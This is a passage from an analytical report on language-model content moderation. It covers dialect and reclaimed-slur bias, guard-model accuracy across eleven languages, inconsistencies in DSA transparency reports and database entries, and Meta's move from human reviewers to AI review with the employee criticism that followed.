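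Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% to 27% of them, depending on the service. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9%, dialect 1% to 7%, and reclaimed slurs up to 10%. These are shares of the errors, so they do not show how likely a service is to flag a post in dialect. The researchers judged that 2% to 13% of the posts were in fact hateful and that the dataset's label was wrong.

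### African American English since 2019

The best-known finding on dialect is from 2019, before platforms used language models for moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises it. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used hate speech datasets, and that models trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, they labelled significantly fewer tweets offensive, so part of the bias came from the annotators.

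*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) tested classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data and found that, in each case, they tended to label African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs.

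Older classifiers still show dialect bias. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard English on average. The number of extra removals this causes depends on the cut-off and the original scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, a rise from 0.3 to 0.54 changes the verdict, but a rise from 0.02 to 0.036 does not.

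A platform that uses policy-as-prompt does not train on such labels, but its language model may already have picked up similar biases. According to research reviewed in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the filters that clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, and reward models, which score answers during later training, often score it lower than other text. The paper also describes work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when a prompt named their race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. A platform that tested for racial bias by writing "the author is Black" into the prompt could therefore miss the bias that dialect triggers.

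More recently, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models preferred to continue a text in standard English even when all the preceding text was in African American English. Doubled negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. The test measured how models continue a text, so it does not show how often they would wrongly remove one. The gap in false positives is well established for trained classifiers, but the evidence for current language models is indirect.

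### Reclaimed slurs

Slurs are harder to test with matched pairs because changing the speaker can change the meaning. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. Twenty-one people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities judged the posts. They also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the author did not.

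Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for authors outside the targeted group, except on the b-word. A system without information about the author therefore tends to treat a reclaimed slur roughly as if an outsider had written it.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, all now several generations old, on the same 300 posts. Four were general models, including GPT-4o, and four were guard or moderation models. Cohen's kappa between each model's verdicts and the annotators' majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The annotators had assumed that each post's author belonged to the group. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only two models did better, and only after the prompt defined the terms. WildGuard, one of the guard models, flagged every reclaimed post.

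Chance and Chang stress that the models did worst on the n-word and best on the b-word, and conclude that the burden falls most heavily on Black users. The annotators' disagreement weakens that comparison. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The models' performance on the three slurs follows the same order. No model could agree reliably with a majority vote that a different handful of annotators might have reversed. WildGuard's result doesn't depend on the annotators' labels, since a model that flags everything is useless whichever posts they call reclaimed.

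Adding definitions to the prompt raised F1 for four models and lowered it for two others. The F1 of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rule. However, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The statement mostly made the model more lenient, so it would also let more real attacks through.

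At least one newer guard model has the same problem. Sabadin and colleagues report that the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, from 2025, flagged 52% of the harmless English cases with reclaimed slurs.

### The same words from a different speaker

Simulated posts let researchers change the apparent author and nothing else. Davidson (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gave such posts to models that can read images. The posts varied in features such as the slur used and the user's demographics, and Davidson compared the models' verdicts with those of 1,854 people. The larger models could match human judgment closely and take context into account, but biases remained.

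For *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, Davidson (2025) generated 210,000 posts as images, covering every combination of user identity, slur, swearing, topic and popularity. Each participant saw 15 random pairs along with a policy like Twitter's, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break it. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate the average effect of each one separately.

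That paper measured effort rather than bias. People took about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one. Three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, also wrote much longer reasoning for those pairs. Davidson could read only Gemini's reasoning, which usually described both posts as breaking the rule and then turned to secondary features, sometimes including the user's identity. An author's identity may therefore matter most in close cases, which are also the ones a platform would most want a person to check.

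A model that agrees with people may still be unfair, because people may be biased too. Different verdicts for different speakers are not always mistakes, however. If a gay man sends his friends a slur, he may mean it affectionately, while the same slur from a stranger may be an attack. A lawyer would treat the author's identity as evidence of what the post meant. But a harmless complaint about noisy neighbours should get the same verdict whoever wrote it.

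A platform often doesn't know who the author is and would have to guess. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried this for Italian and Spanish. They trained one model to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and passed what it had learned to a second model for detecting reclaimed slurs. The combination did no better than a strong ordinary classifier. Even a method that worked would raise legal problems, because EU data protection law gives special protection to information about sexual orientation and ethnic origin.

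### Eleven languages, one test

Comparing languages fairly requires similar test cases in each. HateCheck, which the Delft theses used, and its multilingual version provide such cases, which native-speaking experts wrote or checked. Sabadin and colleagues used the cases to test five open systems in eleven languages. They measured how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counter-speech, and how often it missed implicit hate, which contains no slur or swear word.

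The table gives results in five of the languages for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a 2025 guard model that its developers say covers 119 languages. The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones.

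| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ranking score | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| German | 31% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The model can barely tell hateful Hindi sentences from harmless ones in this script, and passes most of both. Its false-positive rate for Hindi is the lowest of all eleven languages, so a report that gave only false positives would make Hindi speakers look the best treated.

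Another guard model, PolyGuard, made the opposite mistake in Arabic, flagging 69% of the harmless sentences and missing 16% of the hateful ones. Its ranking score was the same 0.59. Whether Arabic speakers lose lawful posts or go unprotected thus depends on the cut-off, but moving it doesn't make the model better at telling hateful Arabic from harmless Arabic. A platform that fears fines for missed posts will choose the lower cut-off, which in Arabic mainly adds wrongful removals.

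More capable models did not close the gap. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, the average ranking score rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and it stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. PolyGuard did no better in Arabic and Hindi, although it was trained on both.

Chance alone always produces some gap between the best and worst language. With about 140 hateful sentences per language, that gap might be roughly ten points in this test, whereas the gap between English and Hindi is 68 points. However, the developers built these guard models to screen requests to chatbots, not posts, and the largest has 8 billion parameters, so a leading model of late 2026 may do much better. The research team, Sabadin and two colleagues, includes staff of Tuteliq, a company that builds such systems, though the paper does not test Tuteliq's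 product.

### Arabic dialects

HateCheck treats Arabic as one language, although a Moroccan and an Egyptian may struggle to understand each other's everyday speech. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, 2026) collected 24,051 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, each labeled as safe or unsafe. MARBERTv2, a classifier trained on such data, reached a macro-F1 of 0.95 and substantially outperformed leading language models given only instructions. Building dialect information into the model improved performance, but naming the dialect in the prompt did not. A platform therefore can't fix its Arabic moderation just by adding "this post is in Algerian Arabic" to the policy.

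Zaghouani found large gaps between dialects with plenty of training data and those of the Maghreb, such as Algerian and Moroccan. Training data does not fully explain such gaps, however. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested models on sexist comments in Saudi, Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, and most scored lowest on Egyptian. Annotators disagreed least often on the Egyptian comments (24.9%), which should have made them easier. Neither the mix of comments nor how strongly they used dialect explained most of the gap. The paper leaves open whether the models know Egyptian Arabic less well or Egyptian annotators judge sexism differently.

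Some of the difficulty is general comprehension. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) translated the same 3,000 multiple-choice questions into five Arabic dialects and found that the performance of 19 open models varied substantially across dialects. The questions are unrelated to moderation, and the models have at most 13 billion parameters.

### Swahili and other African languages

*AfriHate* (2025) provides datasets of hateful and abusive posts in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the regional culture. Swahili is among the easier languages. Mistral 7B, a small and now very old language model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.19 in Swahili without examples and 0.63 with ten. SetFit, a method for training a classifier on a handful of labelled texts, rose from 0.44 without examples to 0.75 with 20, the best result for any of the fifteen languages in that set-up.

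The average score across all fifteen languages was 0.53 with 20 examples. In Moroccan Arabic, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.40 as the researchers added examples. Each language has its own posts, so some languages may have harder cases. Still, the Swahili result suggests that a few labels by native speakers can help a lot, at least with weak models.

### South Asian languages and mixed text

Many people in India write Hindi in Latin letters and switch to English within a sentence. Sabadin and colleagues note that neither language's resources handle such text well, and that most safety tests leave it out. The Hindi sentences in their test are in Latin letters, so the result does not cover Hindi in its own script. They also cite a 2024 study in which chatbots gave unsafe answers more often to questions that mixed languages than to questions in English. That study tested what chatbots write,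 not how they moderate content, but both tasks require a model to recognise harm.

Tamil, Bengali, Urdu and Sinhala are not among the eleven languages. The evidence on several of these comes from campaigners rather than controlled tests. In *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, describes a 2024 experiment in which 22 advertisements were submitted to Meta in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English. The advertisements used derogatory language about Muslims and called for their elimination. Meta approved 14, and three more after small changes that left the message intact. Meta's systems for checking advertisements may differ from those for posts, and without results for each language, the experiment can't show whether Meta's checks worked better in English.

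The Arabic, Swahili and Hindi tests all measure whether a model can recognise hateful, abusive, sexist or unsafe text. None requires it to apply the criminal law of Egypt, Kenya or India. A model that can't recognise an insult in a language is unlikely to decide correctly whether the insult is a crime, but one that can may still get the law wrong, as the German tests showed.

### Why a model reads some languages badly

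One cause is the way software splits text into pieces, called tokens, before a language model reads it. The set of possible tokens depends on the text that the developers used to build it. Common English words usually stay whole, while words in less common languages often break into fragments that mean little by themselves.

In Swahili, the prefix *ha-* turns *tutawafukuza* ("we will drive them out") into *hatutawafukuza* ("we will not drive them out"). Splitting the second word into "hat", "uta", "waf", "uk" and "uza" would hide that prefix, and the last fragment by itself means "sell". A model with enough Swahili in its training learns to put the pieces back together. When Hindi is written in Latin letters, people spell the word for "not" as *nahin*, *nahi* or *nhi*, and each spelling may split differently. The tests compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from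 word splitting.

Platforms can also translate a post into English and judge the translation. This works for plain threats, but a translator can remove an offence by turning a slur into "foreigner", or make a friendly insult look offensive by translating it word for word. Translation also loses wordplay. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, an October 2026 submission by a group that monitors antisemitism, describes a video that uses a juice box emoji for Jews because the two English words sound alike. A similar pun in Arabic would be lost in English.

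Translated training material has the same weakness. According to Sabadin and colleagues, multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data. One of their five systems, a list of offensive words translated from Italian, shows how badly translated material can perform. It flagged 53% of the harmless sentences in English and 4% in Arabic, where it also missed all of the implicit hate.

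Labels are the remaining cause. An annotator who doesn't speak a dialect may take banter for abuse and overlook a local insult. A model trained on those labels learns the same mistakes, and a test that uses them counts the mistakes as correct. Using native speakers helps but doesn't settle every case. French annotators labelled 55% of HateCheck's harmless French sentences as hateful, so the guard models matched the annotators mostly because the annotators did poorly.

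### Official figures and Meta's 98%

The DSA requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break down the accuracy of their automated tools by official EU language. Their reports for the second half of 2025 therefore give separate figures for languages such as German, Polish and Maltese, which users in most other countries don't get. The test by Sabadin and colleagues covers only eight of the 24 official languages. Even for those eight, its results aren't comparable with the platforms' figures, because platforms measure their tools on their own moderation decisions, while the test uses difficult sentences from HateCheck.

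Ranking 24 languages by error rate requires a large sample of checked posts in each. Sabadin and colleagues simulated 20 languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 checked posts per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by an average of 11 percentage points through chance alone. With 800 posts per language, the average gap was four points. A platform could appear to neglect Latvian only because it had checked too few Latvian posts.

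A figure for a whole language can also hide higher error rates for some of its speakers. Suppose a model wrongly flags 12% of harmless German posts by speakers of one variety and 5% of all other harmless German posts. If those speakers write 5% of the harmless posts, the rate for German as a whole is 5.35%, so the official figure would barely reflect the difference. The DSA does not require accuracy figures by dialect or group of speakers, or any figures for Arabic or Turkish, which many people in the EU speak at home.

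Meta (2026) announced in March that its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words. It published no results for individual languages. Supporting a language does not guarantee accuracy in it. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, but scored near chance in both.

The claim may hold better for some offences than for others. Meta's examples are mostly scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, which a system can partly recognise from behaviour, such as a changed password or a fake shop with a real logo. Sabadin and colleagues argue, but have not yet tested, that harmful acts like a demand for money look much the same in every language, while expressions of contempt differ. If they are right, a system could catch scams in Tamil but still fail to recognise hate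 speech in it.

APC objects to Meta's reliance on AI because of the company's record and staffing. After anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka in 2018, consultants working for Meta found that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala. In May 2026 Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, including in teams that work on harmful content. APC adds that former employees have accused Meta of failing to control hate in India, though those accusations are about its past conduct there, not the 98% figure.

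If Meta's system wrongly removes a post by a Tamil speaker in Paris who mixes Tamil with English in Latin letters, the published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the error was rare. Official accuracy figures don't cover Tamil because it is not an EU language, and HateCheck's eleven languages don't include it either.

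## What platforms report, and what their staff say

Outside researchers test models on posts they have collected or written themselves, but only a platform can measure how its systems perform on everything its users post. EU law requires platforms to publish some of those measurements, and Meta publishes others that cover the whole world. In 2026 Meta employees described the company's new systems to newspapers, and their accounts are much less favourable than the figures.

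### Two public records

Online platforms must send a copy of every statement of reasons, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database. Anyone can search and download the entries, which go back to September 2023, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Each entry uses a fixed form, on which the platform states whether the post broke the law or its own rules, chooses one of 17 categories, and indicates whether software found the post and decided on it. The form has no field for the type of software, so a decision based on a fingerprint match looks the same as one made by a language model.

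Platforms also publish transparency reports, which give totals rather than individual decisions. Very large platforms publish them twice a year. The reports cover notices, official orders, moderation staff, and the accuracy and error rate of automated tools. Formats used to vary widely, so the Commission required a common template from July 2025. The first reports in that format came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025, and a second round followed in August. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the template and the database now use the same categories, so outsiders can check the reports against the database.

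TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today's (2026) coverage of the company's August report. Software removed 94.1% of them without human review, up from 93.8% in the previous six months. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, 64 more than half a year earlier but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. At the same rate, about 2.3 million of the 98 million automated removals in early 2026 would have been wrong, or 13,000 a day. The 97.6% estimates actual accuracy if people recheck a random sample of decisions, but if TikTok counts a removal as wrong only when an appeal reverses it, the figure misses wrong removals that users did not appeal.

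### What the accuracy figures measure

Comparing platforms is harder than the common template suggests. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that the eight largest social media platforms gave for their automated tools in the second half of 2025. Most look close to perfect. But if a platform's accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) all describe the same set of posts, they also reveal what share of that set (V) broke the rules:

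V = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

The numerator is the share of verdicts that are wrong, and the denominator is the number of wrong verdicts per violation in the set, counting both misses and wrongful flags. The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' figures; the platforms did not report those results.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violations in the set measured |
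|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% at most |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100%, which is impossible |

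Facebook seems to have measured its tools on something like all posts. Nearly every post is harmless, so the tools are almost always right, although they miss about half of the violations. TikTok seems to have measured its tools on posts that were nearly all violations. Of every 1,000 such posts, about 964 broke the rules. The tools caught 904 of these, missed 60, and wrongly flagged about 22 of the 36 harmless posts, though rounding makes the 22 and the 36 uncertain. Flagging all 1,000 posts would have given a precision of 96.4%, slightly below TikTok's 97.6%, and a higher overall accuracy.

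Snapchat's figures for precision (94%), recall (95%) and accuracy can't all describe the same posts, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 90% or higher, whatever the mix of posts. Snapchat may have averaged the figures over different sets. YouTube's recall would mean that its tools found three out of every 2,000 violations, while its recall for advertisements was 99.96%. The difference is so large that it probably comes from how YouTube counted. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, as the template requires.

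### House rules, not law

The figures in the table cover all moderation, nearly all of which enforces the platforms' own rules. Kaushal and colleagues (2024) estimated that over 99.8% of database entries cite a breach of the platform's terms (cited in Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*). By that estimate, fewer than two entries in a thousand record a ruling that something was illegal.

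Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630 million entries that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Only 2.3 million of them (0.4%) resulted from notices of illegal content under Article 16. Snapchat filed 1.76 million of these, although its own transparency report lists only 2,961 such actions. Without Snapchat's entries, the share falls to 0.09%. A platform that receives a notice can still remove the post under its own rules.

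These shares measure which ground platforms cite, not how much of the removed content was illegal. LinkedIn and Pinterest explain that they file content under house rules if it breaks both those rules and the law. Snapchat and TikTok use house rules as the basis for everything they remove on their own initiative, although TikTok filed more than a hundred such entries citing illegality. Only Snapchat regularly marks house-rule entries as also involving illegal content, doing so for 28.9% of them. X states that it never acts on its own initiative because content is illegal.

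The geographic scope of the decisions supports the same conclusion. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million entries from the database's first four months and found that platforms applied 99% of the decisions across the whole EU and the wider European Economic Area. If platforms had been applying national criminal law, many more restrictions would have been limited to particular countries.

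Outside the EU, Meta counts the posts it blocks in one country because they break local law but not its own standards. The total fell from over 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 to 35 million in the next six months, and then to over 27 million. Meta attributes the decline to automated blocks in Indonesia, one of a few countries where the law requires it to block content at scale. In those cases Meta's software mostly carries out a state's demand, and a language model doesn't have to interpret any statute.

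When a platform reports that its software is 96% precise, the figure therefore measures how precisely the software applies the platform's own rules. A model could reach that precision without being able to apply criminal law, so the figure does not contradict the German tests in which models misapplied section 130. A model has to judge legality only when somebody sends a notice about a post that the platform's rules allow. Such posts are few and tend to be difficult, like the one in the complaint about the Ruritanian neighbours.

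### Where the two records disagree

Trujillo and colleagues found that the transparency reports and the database often don't show the same actions, although they should. The table compares how many times each platform acted on its own initiative under its house rules in the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Transparency report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
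| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

The information on automation is also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. X attributed nearly all of its entries to human moderators, who would have had to act on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. X also labelled almost all of its 218,000 entries as AI-generated media. Yet its transparency report was among the best of the eight, and the researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the report and the database entries.

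Some entries also arrive late. The DSA requires platforms to file them "without undue delay", but the median delay was 30.9 days at X and 17.6 days at TikTok, while YouTube generally took one day.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, studied 1.58 billion database entries from the eight months around the European elections of June 2024. They found no meaningful change in moderation during the campaign, but could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database was too crude to show a change. They also found that problems from the database's first months persisted a year later. Using the database to compare software's errors with people's would mean relying on its automation field, which is among the least reliable.

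### What one statement reveals

If a platform removed the vermin post from the invented case, the database entry would show the date, the type of content, the ground and a category, perhaps "illegal or harmful speech". It would not contain the post, because the Commission excludes moderated content for privacy reasons. A lawyer reading the entry could not tell whether the post broke section 130, or even the house rule.

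The category a platform reports may not help much either. Ranucci and colleagues point out that one of the 17 categories is a catch-all for other breaches of the platform's terms, and that its subcategories include nudity and age limits, which overlap with more specific categories such as the protection of minors. A platform can therefore truthfully choose either. They also had GPT-4.1 match the rules of 31 services to the categories, and it chose the catch-all in 21% of its assignments. This is weak evidence, because one person checked a sample and most of the model's assignments in it did not match theirs.

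The form also has space for an explanation in the platform's own words. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, searched 25 real statements from 25 platforms for any text explaining why the item fell under the rule. There was none in 18 of them, or in 24 under a stricter reading. Brandes, an independent researcher, had a language model code the statements and then checked its work, so the exact numbers could shift with another reader. The user's copy must contain more than the database entry, including information on how to contest the decision, but a bare reference to a rule still doesn't satisfy Article 17.

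### One post in a thousand, one removal in ten

Meta publishes the best-known error figure in the industry. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million of them in three months.

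Because most posts are harmless, mistaken removals should be measured as a share of all removals, not of all posts. According to the same report, Meta's enforcement precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives the counts behind these percentages, which are about 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that makes 52.7 million in the quarter, or roughly 570,000 a day. Dividing each count by the highest error rate that Meta's precision figures allow gives the smallest possible number of removals:

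36.5 million / 0.10 + 16.2 million / 0.13 ≈ 490 million

The same 52.7 million mistakes amount to 0.03% of 200 billion posts and up to 11% of 490 million removals. If Meta had made only those removals, it could have been wrong about 200 million of them, or 41%, and still truthfully reported an error rate of 0.1% of all posts.

Sudden failures also barely change such an insensitive measure. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. Even if false positives had doubled for the whole quarter, they would have totaled about 105 million, or 0.05% of 200 billion posts.

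Precision is a better measure, but averaging it over all removals can hide high error rates in smaller categories. Meta has people label samples of its decisions, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements, and acknowledges that the result covers most but not all of its enforcement. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items per quarter, and on fewer than ten million items in some other areas. Suppose Facebook removed 300 million spam items with a precision of 92% and 8 million hateful posts with a precision of 60%. Its overall precision would be 91.2%, although two in five of the posts it removed as hateful had broken no rule. Meta avoids this problem when it counts wrongful removals, because it estimates them area by area and then adds them up, but the overall percentage that it puts first in its reports mostly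 measures how well it recognises spam.

In its EU reports for the second half of 2025, Meta gives its automated tools a precision of 96% on Facebook and 97% on Instagram, well above its global figures for the third quarter. The gap may arise because the EU figures cover only automated tools and the global ones cover all enforcement. Still, for Instagram, the EU figure implies that 3% of removals are mistakes, while the global figure allows up to 13%.

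### Meta hands review to language models

In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrote that the newest language models had outperformed its existing software and its human reviewers in a test on fake celebrity accounts. It planned to move to such models "over the next few years".

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced the wider change, with results from early tests. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught. Another caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to let AI take the lead only where it had consistently beaten existing systems in all tests, including comparisons with Meta's most experienced reviewers. People would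 still decide appeals over disabled accounts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would also rely less on outside firms such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand.

The change then came faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and that Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises that report and adds that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason. The Decoder applies the 90% to review requests for some types of content, whereas the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies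 it to staff.

Companies have also been cutting jobs. Besides Meta's own cuts of about 8,000, more than a thousand people in Dublin were at risk of losing their jobs in July, 720 of them at a contractor that moderates content and trains AI, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in teams that deal with harmful content.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that during the rollout Meta told employees to switch from Google's Gemini, which had been trained partly on human reviewers' appeal decisions, to its own model, Muse Spark. A test of one model is poor evidence about another because different models can reach different verdicts under the same instructions, as Fasching and Lelkes found with identical sentences.

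Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the first figures that cover part of the rollout. At the end of June, precision was around 91% on Facebook, barely changed from "more than 90%" the year before, and around 92% on Instagram, up from "more than 87%". Meta doesn't separate the decisions of language models from those of people or older software, so the gain on Instagram could come from any of them.

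Meta credits language models with one result, a fall in views of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of all views to 0.07–0.08%. But Meta had announced in March that it was starting to use AI to measure how common violations are, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the models that remove nudity and the models that measure it miss the same pictures, the measured rate will fall further than the real one.

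### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" can mean

In November Meta defended its systems to the Guardian, saying that in its latest tests they made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. The Decoder had reported the same two figures in June, around the time Meta was changing models. Either the results had not changed, or Meta was citing the same tests again.

Both figures are relative, so their meaning depends on how accurate the reviewers were. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. A model that finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer wrongful removals takes down 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. Its precision is 91.9%, a modest gain over the reviewers' 90%. If Meta's "mistakes" include violations that reviewers wrongly left up, the reduction in wrongful removals could be smaller, or zero.

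Software is also cheaper than human reviewers, so a platform can have it review more posts. If Meta used the model to review twice as many posts, wrongful removals would rise from 100 to 174 despite the lower error rate.

In March Meta reported over 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation. If the average improvement is 13%, other areas must have improved much less, and some may have become worse. One obvious possibility is hate speech in a language that the model handles badly, but Meta has not published results for that.

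It also matters which people the model beat, because a contractor who has seconds per post is easier to beat than a specialist with ten minutes. Meta describes its most experienced reviewers as the standard in its testing, but if their verdicts were treated as the correct answers, the model must have been compared with other people to get the 13% figure.

### What employees describe

Employees' criticism began with the Financial Times report in June. One insider said that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users, and that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. In September, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026) reported the trainer's view that human reviewers remain essential.

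*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises the fullest account, which the Guardian published on 25 November. Employees called the change "a mess" and described "skeleton teams", some with half of their former staff. One repeatedly tried to reach colleagues about a problem, then learned that Meta had disbanded their teams. The employees said that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly took down posts. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that the same rules apply to everybody and that people can appeal, and it cited the 13% and 10% figures.

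Anonymous accounts like these are good evidence of what employees see directly, such as a team that can't be reached because it no longer exists, which no transparency report would mention. They are much weaker evidence of error rates. Staff who deal with complaints mostly see mistakes, people who fear for their jobs have a reason to think badly of the replacement, and readers can't question an unnamed source. The June and November reports agree that the models remove harmless posts, but some of the same people may have spoken to both newspapers.

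Meta can test a model on huge numbers of real posts, along with the account history and thread that academic datasets leave out. But it chooses which tests to publish, employs the people who label the answers, and benefits if the model does well. It has not released the posts or the sample sizes.

Meta and the employees may both be right. Meta's systems can make 13% fewer mistakes on average and still do badly on sarcasm in Swahili, and a user with a wrongly removed post is worse off than before if nobody is left to answer. Meta's published precision figures also stop in June 2026, while the employees spoke in November, after months of further cuts.

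### What an independent audit would need

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, has come closer than any other outside body to examining the new systems. In March it welcomed their possible benefits, including better explanations for users and less psychological harm to reviewers, and called for independent oversight and more data. On 1 October it opened an inquiry into how companies should use language models for moderation. It invited public comments on topics including how to test and audit such systems, and will use what it has learned from "early, confidential access" to Meta's rollout.

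Confidential access lets the Board see information that no researcher can, but outsiders can't check its conclusions unless Meta allows it to publish the evidence. Meta also decides how to respond to the Board's recommendations. By the end of 2025 it had answered 326 of them and committed to carrying out 80% of those or exploring whether it could.

A proper audit would start with a random sample of decisions, drawn by the auditor rather than the company. To measure an error rate of about 9% to within one percentage point, the auditor needs roughly 3,100 removals, and as many again for each language or type of content that gets its own figure. Checking Meta's 13% claim takes a larger sample. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of removals and the model in 8.7%, an auditor needs about 7,900 removals by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading both samples at ten minutes per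 post would take about 2,600 hours, which a company of Meta's size could easily pay for.

Finding missed violations takes more work. If one in a thousand of the posts left up breaks the rules, an auditor has to read 100,000 of them to find about 100 violations. The auditor can reduce this work by oversampling posts the model scored as borderline and correcting the estimate to account for it, but that requires access to those scores.

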